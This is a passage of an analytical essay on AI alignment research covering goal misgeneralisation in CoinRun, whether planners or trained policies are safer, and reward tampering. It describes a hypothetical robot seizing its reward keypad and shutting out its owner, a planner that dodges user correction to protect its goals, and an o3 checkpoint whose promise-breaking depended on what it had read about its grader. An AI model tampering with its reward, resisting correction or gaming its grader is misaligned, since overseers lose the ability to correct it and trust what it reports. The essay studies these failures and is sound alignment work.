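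A search with a learned value function can fail in both ways. It exploits the torch within the tree, and beyond the tree it follows the old value function to the wall. With a learned reward model, the two failures combine. The search competently maximises the reward it is given, as it would a misspecified one, but that reward is wrong because the training levels left the intended reward ambiguous.

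### Does the reward matter more for planners?

In the Conjecture post, Millidge argues that for a planner of unlimited power, the reward function is the only thing designers can control, so alignment has to focus on getting it right. For amortised agents, the choice of training data matters too.

The evidence for the second claim is strong. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent coped with coins anywhere.

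More varied training data helps only if it separates the intended goal from its substitutes. CoinRun's levels already varied in layout, but this did not help because the coin was always at the end of the level. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in their training determined whether colour or shape should count. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

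Designers often will not know which situations to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training on the situations where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level in a thousand, always running right lowers the average reward by at most 0.1%, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the regret in such a level can be the full 10 points. Unlike training for average reward, training to minimise the largest regret is guaranteed to prevent goal misgeneralisation in an idealised limit. Current methods for minimising the largest regret help but sometimes still fail.

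Millidge's first claim holds for search with an exact simulator and the true reward, given enough compute. It does not hold for most planners that people build, because they have learned parts, which makes the training data matter as well as the reward. KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning, but the cyclic attack still beat it because self-play had produced too few positions of that kind. Chang and colleagues greatly improved search by changing how their robots' values were trained, without changing the reward.

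A planner could also check its goals before pursuing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and use a learned estimator to reject bad ones, such as targets they cannot reach. It argues that this reduces incompetence and goal misgeneralisation. Checking whether a target is reachable would not help in CoinRun, however, because the agent can reach the end wall.

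### Are trained policies safer?

Millidge thinks amortised agents are probably much safer overall. He expects them to stay close to their past behaviour and to improve gradually and predictably as developers add compute and data. If the data make dangerous behaviour improbable, fitting the data better should make the agent safer. He also hopes such agents could learn a general, fuzzy notion of human values, which he thinks is impossible for planners.

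The torch example supports part of this. A policy network will not search for a reward flaw that it never encountered in training, unless it has learned to reason about reward. But a network can stay close to its past behaviour and still produce unacceptable results, as the CoinRun agent does.

One commenter on the post doubts that we can infer much about unfamiliar data from predictable improvement on familiar data, since nobody can list all the ways in which data might be unfamiliar. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can score equally well on levels with the coin at the end whether it has learned to go to the coin or to the wall.

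Another commenter points out that in reinforcement learning, developers mostly use extra compute to gather more experience. With enough experience, the data would include the same unwanted solutions that a search would find, and the policy would learn them. Removing them from the data might be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. This objection is strong where the agent generates its own data, and weaker where people choose the examples.

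A third objection is that a trained network may search internally. Millidge acknowledges this in a postscript, but thinks a powerful internal search is unlikely because each pass has a fixed length and current architectures lack recurrence. He adds that such a search could form across several passes if the network can carry information between them. The commenter replies that developers will keep trying to build models that optimise more directly, because such models are more useful. Since then, researchers have found plans inside recurrent Sokoban agents, and reasoning models now write thousands of tokens that later passes can read. By Millidge's own criteria, his argument from architecture is much weaker for these systems.

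Someone else in the discussion answers that an agent can behave as if it had a goal without searching for ways to reach it. This is right, and the CoinRun agent may be an example. The lack of search doesn't make the agent safer, though, because a wrong goal can do harm either way.

Developers can also build a planner on top of a trained policy. One commenter imagines a language model proposing broad steps, such as the stages of a project, and a search choosing among them, with further searches to fill in the details. Such a system could avoid the huge search trees that make planning hard in open-ended tasks. Even if the language model were harmless by itself, the search could select the rare proposals that exploit an error in the score.

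So Millidge's conclusion holds best when the policy does not reason about reward and the main danger is an undiscovered flaw in the reward. It does not cover the late o3 checkpoint, whose willingness to break a promise depended on what it had read about its grader.

### When a planner would interfere with its reward

The torch is a flaw in the game. An agent that acts in the real world might also interfere with whatever produces its reward, such as a sensor, a program or a person. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced planner would probably do this if it has to learn its goal from the rewards it observes.

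A cleaning robot might be rewarded according to a score that its owner enters on a keypad every evening. The robot could explain all its past rewards either by the state of the floor or by the number entered on the keypad. If it presses the keys itself and gets a reward, it has refuted the first explanation. No observation can refute the second, because every reward comes through the keypad.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

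1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers want.
4. It can test the two explanations against each other at little cost, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
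6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to try the keypad. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 a day from cleaning, and thinks there is a 1% chance that pressing the keys would earn it 1 a day. A test costs one day's cleaning. Over the following T days, its expected gain is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times T - 0.5$$

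which is positive once T exceeds 100. The last two assumptions imply that the robot could then take control of the keypad and keep its owner away from it.

The calculation also shows why Cohen and colleagues consider myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, as a possible defence. A robot that maximises reward over only the next month would not run the test. They also discuss other defences, including imitating people and avoiding risk, and have concerns about all of them.

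The third assumption probably fails for AlphaZero. Its simulator contains only a board and pieces, so its search tree doesn't include the computer that records the result. Cohen expects that agents doing useful work in the wider world will need models that include things like that computer.

Critics who share Turner's view argue that an agent can form a hypothesis without acting on it. One gives the example of a monk who believes a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he wants. Cohen answers with an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use reward to learn what counts as success and then pursue whatever produces it. This argument is convincing for agents that learn their goal while they act, but it applies less clearly to a trained network with fixed weights that receives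 no reward in use.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An earlier paper offers a way to build planners that do not want to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a planner whose reward function is a program that the planner might be able to change. Let Θ_t stand for the settings of that program at time t. An ordinary planner at time k chooses actions to maximise the first of these sums, and Everitt and colleagues propose the second:

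$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In the first sum, each future state S_t is scored by the reward function in place at that time, so the planner can increase the sum by changing the function. In the second, today's reward function scores every future state. If the robot evaluates a future in which it has rewritten its reward function but the floor is still dirty, today's function gives that future a low score.

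They illustrate this with a grid containing two rocks and a diamond. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, but the program starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. The table shows the final reward per step if the agent brings in everything it wants.

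| Planner | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings to reward both, and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses today's function and plans for how later changes will affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses today's function and ignores the effect of later changes | Lets the user correct it, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

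The planner in the second row has no incentive to gain reward by changing the program, but it does have an incentive to stop its future self from working against its present aims. It therefore avoids correction, and by the user's standard it does even worse than the ordinary planner. The planner in the third row plans as if its present aims will always control its actions, so it has no incentive to protect them.

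These results depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. The reward function must not affect the rest of the world, for example by showing other agents that the agent can be trusted, and it must score states of the world rather than its own settings. For the second planner, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. A planner that protects its reward function from accidents will also protect it from correction, so designers have to choose whether they want that protection.

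An agent that uses today's reward function can still feed it false information. The faulty switch in the mouse's maze doesn't change the reward function, but it triggers the signal that the function takes as input. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. A planner that scored actions by the cheese eaten in its model would avoid the switch, but the model would have to predict the cheese correctly.

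The proposal also assumes that the designers can give the planner a reward function to apply to imagined futures. The cleaning robot has only its owner's scores, so it would have to learn the function from them, and it might learn one that rewards high scores on the keypad. Tampering with the keypad would then rate highly even under the robot's current function.

For such cases, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats feedback as evidence about what its owner intended. The agent would gain nothing by entering scores itself, because those scores would not be evidence of its owner's wishes. It would still have a reason to seek more information, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the owner. The designers would also have to specify how the owner's scores relate to the owner's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this from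 experience.
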